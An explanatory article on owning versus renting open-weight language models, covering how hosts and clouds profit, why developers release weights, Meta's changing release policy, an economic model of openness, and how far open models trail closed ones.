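# Owning versus renting open-weight language models, and how cloud providers profit from them

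## What does it mean to own or rent a language model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies use language models to write software, answer customers and summarise documents, but many never possess the model they use. They send text over the internet to a firm that runs the model and pay for the output. Some developers publish models for anyone to download. Meta has done this with Llama, Alibaba with several of its Qwen models, and the Chinese start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI with DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. Customers can run these models themselves, and so can cloud companies that had no part in making them. In *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, the analyst firm RedMonk classes 51% of the 96 models it follows as open in some way.

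A business can rent a language model by paying for access to one that someone else runs, or own one by holding a copy of its weights under a licence and controlling where that copy runs. Owning in this sense doesn't mean holding the copyright, and RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights at all.

### Weights, tokens and accelerators

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A developer starts with an architecture, the design that determines which calculations the model performs on its input. Training then repeatedly adjusts the numbers used in those calculations until the outputs are good. McGraw Hill's *Why AI's Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* compares the weights to "millions or billions of adjustable dials", though nobody sets them by hand. Open-weight models range from under a billion weights to nearly three trillion, according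 to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

A model's weights are numbers stored in a file, which costs almost nothing to copy. Running the model costs much more, because the machines need to keep all the weights in fast memory to answer quickly. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Software first splits the customer's text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. The model then generates its reply one token at a time, with a new pass of arithmetic through its weights for each. An ordinary processor could do this arithmetic, but very slowly. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, are faster because they have thousands of small cores that multiply grids of numbers in parallel. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank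 of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), puts the speed-up at several orders of magnitude.

Carpinelli and colleagues also describe the two usual ways of charging. A firm that sells a model's answers charges per million tokens, while a firm that rents out the machines charges per GPU-hour, meaning one accelerator for one hour. If nobody uses the model overnight, a customer who pays by the token owes nothing for those hours, but one who pays by the hour is still charged unless somebody switches the machines off.

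### Open-weight and open-source models

Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. A developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The definition does not require the data itself, because a developer may have trained on data it cannot share. This exception is contested, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), which reserves "fully open" for releases that also include the training data, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2.

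The developer of an open-weight model has to release much less. Meta, for instance, publishes Llama's weights and the code to run them, but withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence conditions (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the official documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about training. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 stated how much data the developer had used, but none gave access to the training code or enough information to replicate the data. This result is partly true by construction, because Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data to decide which releases counted as open-source. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks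 for.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. These downloads include image generators and small text classifiers, so the fall may partly reflect a change in what people wanted to download. Still, 2025 was the first year in which models without disclosed training data overtook truly open-source ones.

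Licences also vary, sometimes within one model family. Alibaba released the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache, a standard open-source licence, but the 2.4-trillion-weight version under one that restricts commercial use.

An insurer that downloads an open-weight model can run it for as long as the licence allows, and can usually train it further on its own claims letters. With only the weights, however, the insurer cannot check what went into the original training or rebuild the model with newer data. If it wants a better version, it has to wait for the developer to release one or switch to another developer's model.

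### Four ways to get a model's answers

Suppose this insurer wants a model to summarise claims letters, which contain medical details. It has four options.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the machines | Who can see the letters | Who collects the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a closed model | The developer, or a cloud it authorises | The developer or that cloud | Whoever runs the service | The developer, and the cloud if there is one |
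| Pay a host for an open-weight model | The host | The host, often on leased machines | The host | The host; the developer only under a licence or contract |
| Run a copy on rented machines | The insurer | A cloud keeps up the hardware; the insurer operates the model | The insurer; the cloud only as far as contract and security controls allow | The cloud |
| Run a copy on its own machines | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer | Sellers of servers, electricity and staff time |

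Plenty of customers mix these. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models.

A closed model doesn't have to run on its developer's machines, which complicates the closed-model row. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, but cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). One of these marketplaces is Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out many firms' models. AWS deploys the models inside its own network, in accounts that their developers cannot access, according to its page *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. An insurer that uses Claude through Bedrock therefore sends its letters to Amazon's machines and not to Anthropic.

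Anthropic still requires AWS to keep customers' prompts to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the models' outputs, for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review them. According to AWS's *Data retention*, none of this text goes to Anthropic, but a customer who forbids retention needs a special exemption to use these models. AWS keeps suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days, but its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule. AWS gives no reason there. A plausible one is that the rule would achieve little, since anyone who disliked it could download gpt-oss and run it somewhere else.

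A host can download an open-weight model like anyone else, and needs no such arrangement with the developer as long as it keeps to the licence. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) follows three specialist hosts, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, as the best gauges of this business. He expects that the big clouds also have a major share, but has not seen them break down usage by type of model. Many inference start-ups themselves lease capacity from cloud firms and resell it, though The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that some have begun to buy chips because they cannot secure enough capacity.

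Running a copy on one's own premises is practical mainly for smaller models, such as IBM's Granite models, which have 30 billion weights or fewer. RedMonk considers Kimi K3 very unlikely to run locally anywhere, so an insurer that wants to own Kimi K3 will probably run its copy on rented accelerators.

That insurer would own its copy of the weights and rent everything needed to run it, a distinction that talk of "owning your AI" tends to blur. Owning the copy means the insurer no longer depends on a particular model supplier. Nobody can alter the copy or withdraw it from service, and if the cloud raises its prices, the insurer can move the file to another cloud. But the insurer still depends on suppliers of machines, because it has to rent accelerators at the market price for every hour the model is in use.

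Fireworks AI's *Own your specialized intelligence* uses the slogan "Intelligence is power. Own yours" to advertise a platform where customers train and run open models on machines that Fireworks manages. Whether such a customer owns its model depends on whether its contract lets it take the trained weights and run them elsewhere. If not, it is renting a customised model. AWS, by contrast, has Claude's weights on its own machines, but it doesn't own its copy because it runs the model on Anthropic's terms.

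### Where one payment goes

Suppose the insurer doesn't want to deal with models. It subscribes to a claims-handling application, paying a monthly fee for each employee who uses it. The application company builds the product and finds the customers, but it may not run a model itself. For each letter, it sends text to a host and pays by the token. It might reach the host through a router such as OpenRouter, which connects developers to hundreds of models through a single interface. The payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in August 2026.

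The host uses accelerators to generate tokens. If it has no machines of its own, it rents them from a data-centre owner. That owner may be a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies. Carpinelli and colleagues cite a figure of 65% for the combined share of the world's cloud market held by AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Alibaba Cloud is the most notable hyperscaler in China. The owner may also be a "neocloud" such as CoreWeave or Nebius, a newer company that specialises in machines for AI. Data-centre owners buy servers from assemblers like Dell or Supermicro. The assemblers fit the servers with accelerators from chip designers, led by Nvidia, and the designers pay manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC to make the chips. Few firms compete at each stage of the hardware business, and Carpinelli and colleagues describe their profit margins as high.

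If the application uses a closed model, the model's developer collects the token price, or part of it when a cloud makes the sale, and spends much of that money on computing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent 55% of it, or about $9 billion, on compute and infrastructure. That share is an average over the whole company, so it doesn't give the cost of summarising one letter. A year earlier, Anthropic had spent about two dollars on computing for every dollar of revenue.

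The companies in the chain also don't pay each other letter by letter. *Who Sells AI Inference, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's revenue for the quarter to 30 September 2026 was $3,661 million, with 98% coming from customers' advance commitments and only about $73 million from on-demand services. A host that has reserved machines under such a contract may have to pay for them even in a month when the insurer sends no letters. Some of Anthropic's computing contracts likewise require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use. The token seller therefore carries much of the risk that customers stay away, while the owner of the machines is protected by its contract.

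Some of the money also returns to the cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, and Anthropic owes them a combined $269 billion or more for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). An application company that rents Claude on Bedrock pays Amazon, which passes on Anthropic's share, and Anthropic then pays Amazon for machines. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the industry as a network for similar reasons. A firm that supplies another in one deal may be its customer in the next, and many firms do several jobs. Google co-designs its own accelerators, owns data centres, trains the Gemini models and sells applications that use them, so a payment for one of those applications can pass through several of its businesses without leaving the company.

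If the application company switches to an open-weight model, the host downloads the weights, quite possibly from Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. The application company, the host, the data-centre owner and the chipmaker are still paid. The developer, which paid for the training, gets nothing from the sale unless it is also the host or has a licence or contract that entitles it to a share.

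## Why do companies give away models that are expensive to train?

Some developers charge hosts nothing to sell their models because they make money from something else, such as chips or advertising, and expect that business to do better when good models are cheap. Others are little known and have few paying customers to lose. Several developers that give models away still keep their best ones closed, so the benefits of free release must have limits.

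### The complement argument

Two products are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Cheap flights to Miami, for example, raise demand for the city's hotels. The programmer Joel Spolsky used this example in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), a post on his blog Joel on Software. He was trying to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write software that anyone could copy for free, and he answered that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". A company commoditises a product when it gets so many sellers to offer near-identical versions that competition holds the price close to cost.

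Microsoft increased demand for its software by helping to make personal computers cheap. It licensed its operating system to IBM non-exclusively, so it could also sell it to the hundreds of manufacturers that had copied IBM's machine. Competition among those manufacturers made computers cheap and hard to profit from, and the extra computers they sold needed Microsoft's software. Spolsky similarly argued that IBM later spent money on open-source software because it was becoming a consulting company, and cheap business software brings consultants work. *Laws of Tech* describes this strategy as an alternative to vertical integration. A company doesn't have to take over a neighbouring business if it can make that business so competitive that nobody in it can raise prices.

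Language models and the chips that run them are complements too. Suppose a chipmaker has trained a model. If it keeps the weights private and sells access, it earns $100 million a year after paying for the machines that run the model. If it publishes the weights, it loses this income to competing hosts. But access also gets cheaper, so other companies use the model more and together buy 10,000 more accelerators a year. Whoever makes those accelerators earns $20,000 on each. The table uses these invented figures to compare a chipmaker with 80% of the accelerator market to one with 30%.

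| | Large chipmaker | Small chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the accelerator market | 80% | 30% |
| Extra accelerators it sells | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Extra profit on accelerators | $160 million | $60 million |
| Model fees it gives up | $100 million | $100 million |
| Result of publishing the weights | Gains $60 million | Loses $40 million |

The extra accelerators bring the whole industry $200 million, so a chipmaker gains from the release only if it has more than half of the market. A company with a smaller share pays the full cost of giving the model away while its competitors get most of the new sales.

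The table excludes the cost of training because the chipmaker has already spent that money, whether or not it releases the weights. That cost matters when the company decides whether to train a model at all. If training costs $300 million, the large chipmaker needs almost two years of extra sales to recover it, and by then customers may have moved on to a newer model.

The 10,000 extra accelerators are the hardest number to estimate, because they have to be sales that would not have happened otherwise. If an equally good free model already exists, one more may add almost nothing. Spolsky faced this problem when he tried to explain why Netscape published the code of its web browser although Microsoft's browser was already free. He suggested that Netscape wanted to stop Microsoft from gaining a monopoly and then making the web more expensive to use, for instance by raising the price of Windows.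 He admitted that this argument was "a little bit tortured" and that, more likely, Netscape's managers didn't know what they were doing. Cheap browsers were supposed to help Netscape sell server software, but the software sold badly and the company's new owner dropped it.

It's easy to find a complement after the fact for almost anything a company gives away. That explanation is more convincing when the company itself has described the link between the two, or when it stops giving the product away once the link weakens.

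### What different companies gain

Nvidia comes closest to the large chipmaker in the table. It publishes its own family of models, Nemotron, but also profits when customers run somebody else's free model on its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was open about this on an earnings call in May 2025, when he told investors that America wins if models like DeepSeek and Qwen run best on American infrastructure. The same incentive helps explain why Nvidia would want to own Hugging Face, where people download everyone's models.

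But free weights can also make it easier to leave Nvidia. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists software that runs the model on chips from AMD, Apple and Intel as well as Nvidia. Meta buys accelerators in huge numbers and would like their makers to compete. Spolsky thought that Sun Microsystems, which sold computers, made a mistake by promoting the Java programming language, because Java let the same program run on anyone's computer. A free model likewise helps Nvidia only as long as customers still prefer to run it on Nvidia's chips.

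Free models are much more loosely linked to Meta's main product, advertising on Facebook and Instagram. A shop might write more advertisements if it had a free model, but DeepSeek's would do as well as Llama. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave other reasons in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, the letter he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama didn't undercut its revenue as it would for a closed developer. He also expected competition to stay so intense that publishing any one model would not give away a large lead. On Meta's earnings call for the second quarter of 2025, its finance chief, Susan Li, said that generative AI wouldn't be a meaningful source of revenue that year or the next. In terms of the table, Meta was giving up almost no fees, so even a small benefit could justify the release.

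The main benefit Zuckerberg described was independence. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want another company to have similar control over the models in Meta's products. But Meta could also have got this independence by keeping Llama private. He published it because a model also needs tools, cheaper ways to run it and engineers who know it. He argued that these would not develop if only Meta used Llama, and that Llama would then do no better than the closed versions of the Unix operating system had done against Linux. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data-centre designs, because suppliers adopted them as standards.

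In the letter, Zuckerberg writes much more about Meta's costs and its suppliers than about selling advertisements. In August 2026 he published another essay on AI, about 6,500 words long, which according to PPC Land never mentions advertising. Llama may help Meta sell more advertisements, as some commentators argue, but Zuckerberg hasn't given that as his reason for releasing it.

OpenAI does sell access to models, so it has more to lose by giving them away. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss under the Apache licence but kept its flagship models closed. OpenAI said the open models complement the ones it hosts and would help smaller organisations that lacked the budget or flexibility for closed models. Anyone who wanted image input or built-in tools was still better off with the paid service. This works like the free tier of a subscription. OpenAI loses nothing when someone who would not otherwise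 have paid downloads gpt-oss, and some of those people may buy the stronger model later. It loses money if a paying customer decides that gpt-oss is good enough, so it has a reason to keep its paid models clearly better than the free ones.

Competition was probably another reason to release weights. In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing its approach was not its highest priority. A customer who insists on holding the weights can't buy them from a developer that only sells access, and will take a Chinese model if that is the best one available.

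Start-ups like DeepSeek and Moonshot had no established business for a free model to support, but they needed a way to reach customers abroad. A little-known Chinese company that wants to sell access abroad has to hire salespeople, satisfy each customer's security reviewers and perhaps negotiate with the large clouds. If it publishes the weights, foreign hosts can do this work by downloading the model and selling access to their existing customers. A bank that refuses to send its documents to China can use the same model on machines in Virginia. The start-up gives up fees on those sales, but it probably would not have made most of them itself.

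Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that open source was more a matter of culture than of commerce. He said that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving field, and that DeepSeek's real value lay in its team. Publishing the work, he said, earned the company respect and helped it attract talented people. DeepSeek could take this view because a hedge fund that Liang also ran was funding the research. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, Justin Wong, an engineer at the company, wrote that it wanted above all to make a name for itself, and that a closed K2 would have attracted far less attention.

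Both companies have published their strongest models, whereas OpenAI published a weaker one, which fits the difference in what they stood to lose. Publishing a model can spread it widely. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. But a company earns nothing directly from models derived from its own. Alibaba and Amazon both release models and can earn money from the machines that run them. A start-up without a cloud business has to make money from its reputation in some other way, and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 now puts conditions on large commercial hosts.

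### Meta's changes of policy

Meta has changed its policy several times, so its record is a better test of these motives than any single statement. It released the first Llama in February 2023. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how the Llama family gave Meta influence over the industry while its competitors earned more by selling access.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) describes this as a possible retreat from open-sourcing. Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason, because he expected models to approach superintelligence. Asked about this on Meta's earnings call, he added a commercial reason. Some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, and publishing those might be "primarily helping competitors". He also said his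 thinking had not particularly changed, since Meta had never published everything.

On 8 April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its expensively rebuilt research group, and kept the weights private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Zuckerberg promised to add open models to the Muse family later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), and The Next Web (2026) also reported that Meta was presenting the change as temporary. Companies that had built products on Llama could upgrade to Meta's newest model only by renting it.

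They had to wait four months for Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that run on a laptop. Meta made these by distillation, training them on the outputs of the larger, closed Muse Spark. In an essay published with them on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models had to compete with Chinese ones. He asked Washington to remove obstacles for American developers and opposed restrictions on foreign open models. Meta also announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan described as its most advanced model on the market. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the weights were expected within weeks and that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

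On 15 October, Meta released the weights of Spark as promised, under the name Muse Spark Open. Three days earlier, it had introduced Muse Wonder, a more capable model whose weights it kept private. So Meta already had a better model to sell when it gave Spark away.

The reasoning in Zuckerberg's 2024 letter can explain this. He wrote that releasing Llama cost Meta little because the company did not sell access to models. Meta now sells developers access to Muse through an API, so it may lose fees to other hosts when it publishes a model. It loses less if its highest-paying customers have already moved to Muse Wonder. The licence also protects some income. Meta describes its commercial terms as "limited" and says that "many developers" can use the model for free, which implies that others can't.

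Muse Spark Open also avoids the problem Zuckerberg raised in July 2025, that outsiders can't use very large models. Its 816 billion weights take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each, so they fit on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Producing each token uses only 42 billion of the weights, so the computers can generate text at a usable speed.

Meta may also have had reasons other than fees for its release decisions. Ars Technica notes that users had given Llama a lukewarm reception. A company that has just spent billions on a new research group might also want to keep the result to itself, regardless of fees. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety could explain some of the delay, since Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it.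 Three or four releases are too few for outsiders to tell which reason mattered most. Despite its support for open models, Meta did not give away its best model in either April or October 2026. Customers who rely on Meta for weights can expect to get them late and may not get them at all.

### When a developer also sells access

Some developers publish a model and also charge for running it. Alibaba, for instance, offers Qwen3-32B for download under the Apache licence and sells access to it on Alibaba Cloud. Xu and colleagues (revised November 2026) use Alibaba as the main example for a mathematical model of how such a developer chooses its price and how open to be.

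The paper's model has two periods and three companies. An incumbent developer sells access to its language model from the start. A deployer, such as the company that makes the insurer's claims-handling application, adapts the language model to its own product. In the second period, a rival developer, called the entrant, offers an equally capable language model. Openness, written η, is a single number for everything the incumbent publishes that makes adaptation cheaper, including documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights.

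In the first period the incumbent sets η and charges either a high or a low fee, w, for each unit of use. The deployer then decides how good to make its application. People use the application in proportion to its quality, so one letter, Q, can stand for both quality and use. The deployer earns θ per unit of use, pays w to the incumbent and spends cQ²/(1 + η) on adaptation, where c is a constant. Its profit is highest when

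Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c.

Use therefore rises if the incumbent lowers its fee or becomes more open.

In the second period, the deployer can stay with the incumbent or switch to the entrant. If it stays, it can use what it has learned about the incumbent's model, such as where the model tends to fail and how best to test it. This experience divides the cost of adaptation by 1 + kQ, where Q is first-period use and k is the strength of learning. If the deployer switches, the experience is useless, but much of what the incumbent published still helps with the entrant's model. This divides the cost of adaptation by 1 + η. Both developers charge the low fee in this period and are equally open, so the deployer stays only if kQ is at least η.

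The incumbent thus has a dilemma. Openness brings in more use and more income now, but it also makes it easier for the deployer to leave. Xu and colleagues show that the incumbent will choose one of three strategies, depending on how strong learning is. They call these Harvest, Defend and Dominate. One of their illustrations sets θ at 5, c at 1, the two fees at 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness at 1.5. Their formulas then give these results for three values of k:

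| | Harvest (k = 0.10) | Defend (k = 0.20) | Dominate (k = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.50 | 0.33 | 1.29 |
| First-period use | 3.1 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Deployer's choice in the second period | Switches | Stays | Stays |
| Incumbent's income over both periods | 7.8 | 7.9 | 9.0 |

As learning strengthens, the incumbent's openness falls sharply and then rises. When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would require the incumbent to close its model almost completely, which isn't worth it. The incumbent therefore chooses Harvest, in which it opens up fully, charges the high fee while it can and lets the deployer go. Once the strength of learning, k, passes about 0.19, the income from keeping the deployer is worth more than the use the incumbent loses by being less open, so it switches to Defend and cuts openness from 1.5 to about 0.3.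 As k rises further, the deployer's experience ties it more closely to the incumbent, so the incumbent can open up a little again without losing it. Above about 0.24, the incumbent switches to Dominate and cuts its fee to 0.5. Openness jumps above 1.1, but the deployer stays because it uses the model so much and learns so much about it.

According to Xu and colleagues, a government requirement of full openness would help in the Defend case, because the incumbent would become more open without raising its fee, but it can do harm in the Dominate case. There, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer once it is fully open, so it has no reason to charge a low fee at the start. It raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5 to earn what it can before the deployer leaves. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" if the harm in the first period is greater than the benefit of easier switching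 in the second.

In this illustration, the trap occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value these settings allow. At k = 0.26, the requirement cuts first-period use from 5.4 to 3.1. The total benefit to the companies and users falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, a net loss. At k = 0.25, the second-period gain is larger and the requirement does more good than harm. Xu and colleagues also find that the trap can disappear if some of the deployer's experience carries over to the entrant's model.

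Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the government pays the deployer 0.5 for each unit of use, and the low fee is 0.8. Without the subsidy, an incumbent facing k = 0.183 chooses Dominate and charges 0.8. The subsidy supports demand and makes a high fee more profitable than before, so the incumbent moves to Defend and charges 2.5. The deployer then pays 2.0 per unit after the subsidy, more than twice the original price. Openness drops from 0.62 to 0.38, and first-period use falls by about 40%. This outcome, too, occurs only in a small range of k, from roughly 0.180 to 0.187. At lower values, between about 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy increases openness by moving the incumbent from Defend to Harvest. Both developers, the deployer and the users all gain, before counting what the government spends.

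Nobody has measured k for a real application, but Xu and colleagues propose doing so by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing how much work it takes them to adapt that model and a rival. Some evidence suggests that adaptation mostly takes people's time. In one study they cite, a two-hour training run to adapt a small Llama model cost about $3 in computing, but the researchers rated the engineering effort as high.

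Xu and colleagues also find that if the incumbent and the deployer are one company, and it uses only its own model, it chooses full openness because it can't lose its own application to a rival. Meta was in roughly this position in 2024, when it trained Llama for its own products and didn't sell access. Now that it has outside customers who might leave, it has a reason to be less open.

The comparison is limited because Xu and colleagues leave out self-hosting and rival hosts. Their deployer always pays the developer for access, even when the developer is fully open. With a real open-weight model, the deployer can download the weights and run them itself, or use a host that pays the developer nothing. Harvest, which combines full openness with a high fee, would then be hard to sustain, because customers could get the same model for less from another host on release day, without waiting for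 a rival model. Seven outside platforms, including Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI, offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it. A developer facing such competition can charge a high fee only if its licence restricts other hosts or its own service is better than theirs.

Xu and colleagues also exclude the developer's other income, such as Nvidia's chip sales. Their results therefore apply best to a company that makes its money by selling access to its own model and publishes enough to help customers adapt the model, but not enough for anyone else to sell it.

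## Do model weights give their owner a lasting advantage?

A developer that keeps its weights private can charge more than it costs to run the model, because nobody else can sell the same one. Many people in the industry doubt that this advantage lasts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Rivals produce a model that is about as good within months.
2. Once one of them publishes its weights, hosts compete to sell that model, and few customers will pay much more than it costs to run.
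3. The developer can charge a premium again only if it trains a better model, and each new model brings a new training bill.
4. Therefore, a set of weights gives its owner an advantage for only a few months, and the developer has to keep paying to renew it.

This conclusion applies to each set of weights on its own. Even if it is true, a developer might make money for years by always having the next model ready or by owning something else that customers need.

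### The "no moat" memo

A well-known early version of the argument came from Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, who circulated a memo inside the company in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The memo leaked, and the research firm SemiAnalysis published it a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), with a note disagreeing with it.

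Sernau's evidence came from the weeks after Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023. Hobbyists and academics were adapting it with a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of extra numbers instead of all the model's weights. This cost about $100 for the most popular model sizes. Berkeley researchers spent a similar sum to train a chat model called Koala. ChatGPT did slightly better, but users preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good, and he urged Google to publish some small models itself.

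Sernau was right that free models would stay close to the best closed ones, but he underestimated what this would cost. The $100 paid only for changes to a model that Meta had already trained at its own expense. He also thought giant models were slowing Google down and small ones would win because people could improve them faster. But Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is about five times the size of the 540-billion-weight model he gave as an example of waste.

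Catching up may still cost less than leading. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga (2026), cites estimates of $79 million for the computing used to train GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's base model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs, and a later account added $294,000 for one of the last stages of training. Most of the evidence for these low costs came from DeepSeek itself, and later analyses questioned it.

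### How far open-weight models trail

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this from a composite index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

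The gap depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since because no better open-weight model has appeared. Raschka also gives the gap at release for some earlier models: 71 days for the largest Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over many days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. It looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for error in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treated the two models as level if the open-weight one scored higher in at least 5% of these samples.

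That generous standard gives an average gap of four months. The gap is six months if the open-weight model has to score higher outright. Epoch previously found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, using the generous standard.

Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, based on a fit to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can handle. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can.

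Mozilla also found that open-weight models were improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That projection is uncertain because it relies on what Mozilla calls a simplified reproduction of METR's method, and because Epoch's average gap has grown slightly.

How far open models appear to lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on public questions. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

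The gap between open-weight and closed models is also larger for some kinds of work than for others. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity in October 2026, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, but the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

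The overall gap on public tests is therefore between two and six months, though it may be larger for unusual or difficult work. Raschka and Epoch both point out that developers may also have stronger unreleased models. Those models matter for judging who has the best technology, but they don't earn fees because nobody can buy them.

### How distillation helps rivals catch up

A developer can catch up with a competitor by distilling the competitor's model. The developer sends that model a large number of prompts and trains its own model on the replies. This requires only the access that any customer can buy, not the competitor's weights. Meta also used distillation to make its small Muse Glimmer models from Muse Spark.

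In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of doing this to Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. Taboga reports that Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, and that these concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, where Kimi K3 later got its best results. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train K3.

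Taboga gives two reasons why distillation may copy less than it appears to. One is that errors build up over long tasks. Suppose a model has to repair a program in 100 steps, which include reading files, changing the code and running tests. An imitator learns from the steps that the stronger model took. If it makes a different choice at some point, it may end up in a situation that the stronger model never got into, and then it has no example to follow. If the chance of such a departure is ε at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

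1 − (1 − ε)^T.

When ε is 1%, this comes to about 10% for a task of 10 steps, 63% for 100 steps and 95% for 300.

The stronger model has usually been trained with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks itself and gets a reward when it succeeds. It makes mistakes along the way and learns to recover from them. A model that imitates it is trained mostly on the finished results, so it gets little practice at recovering.

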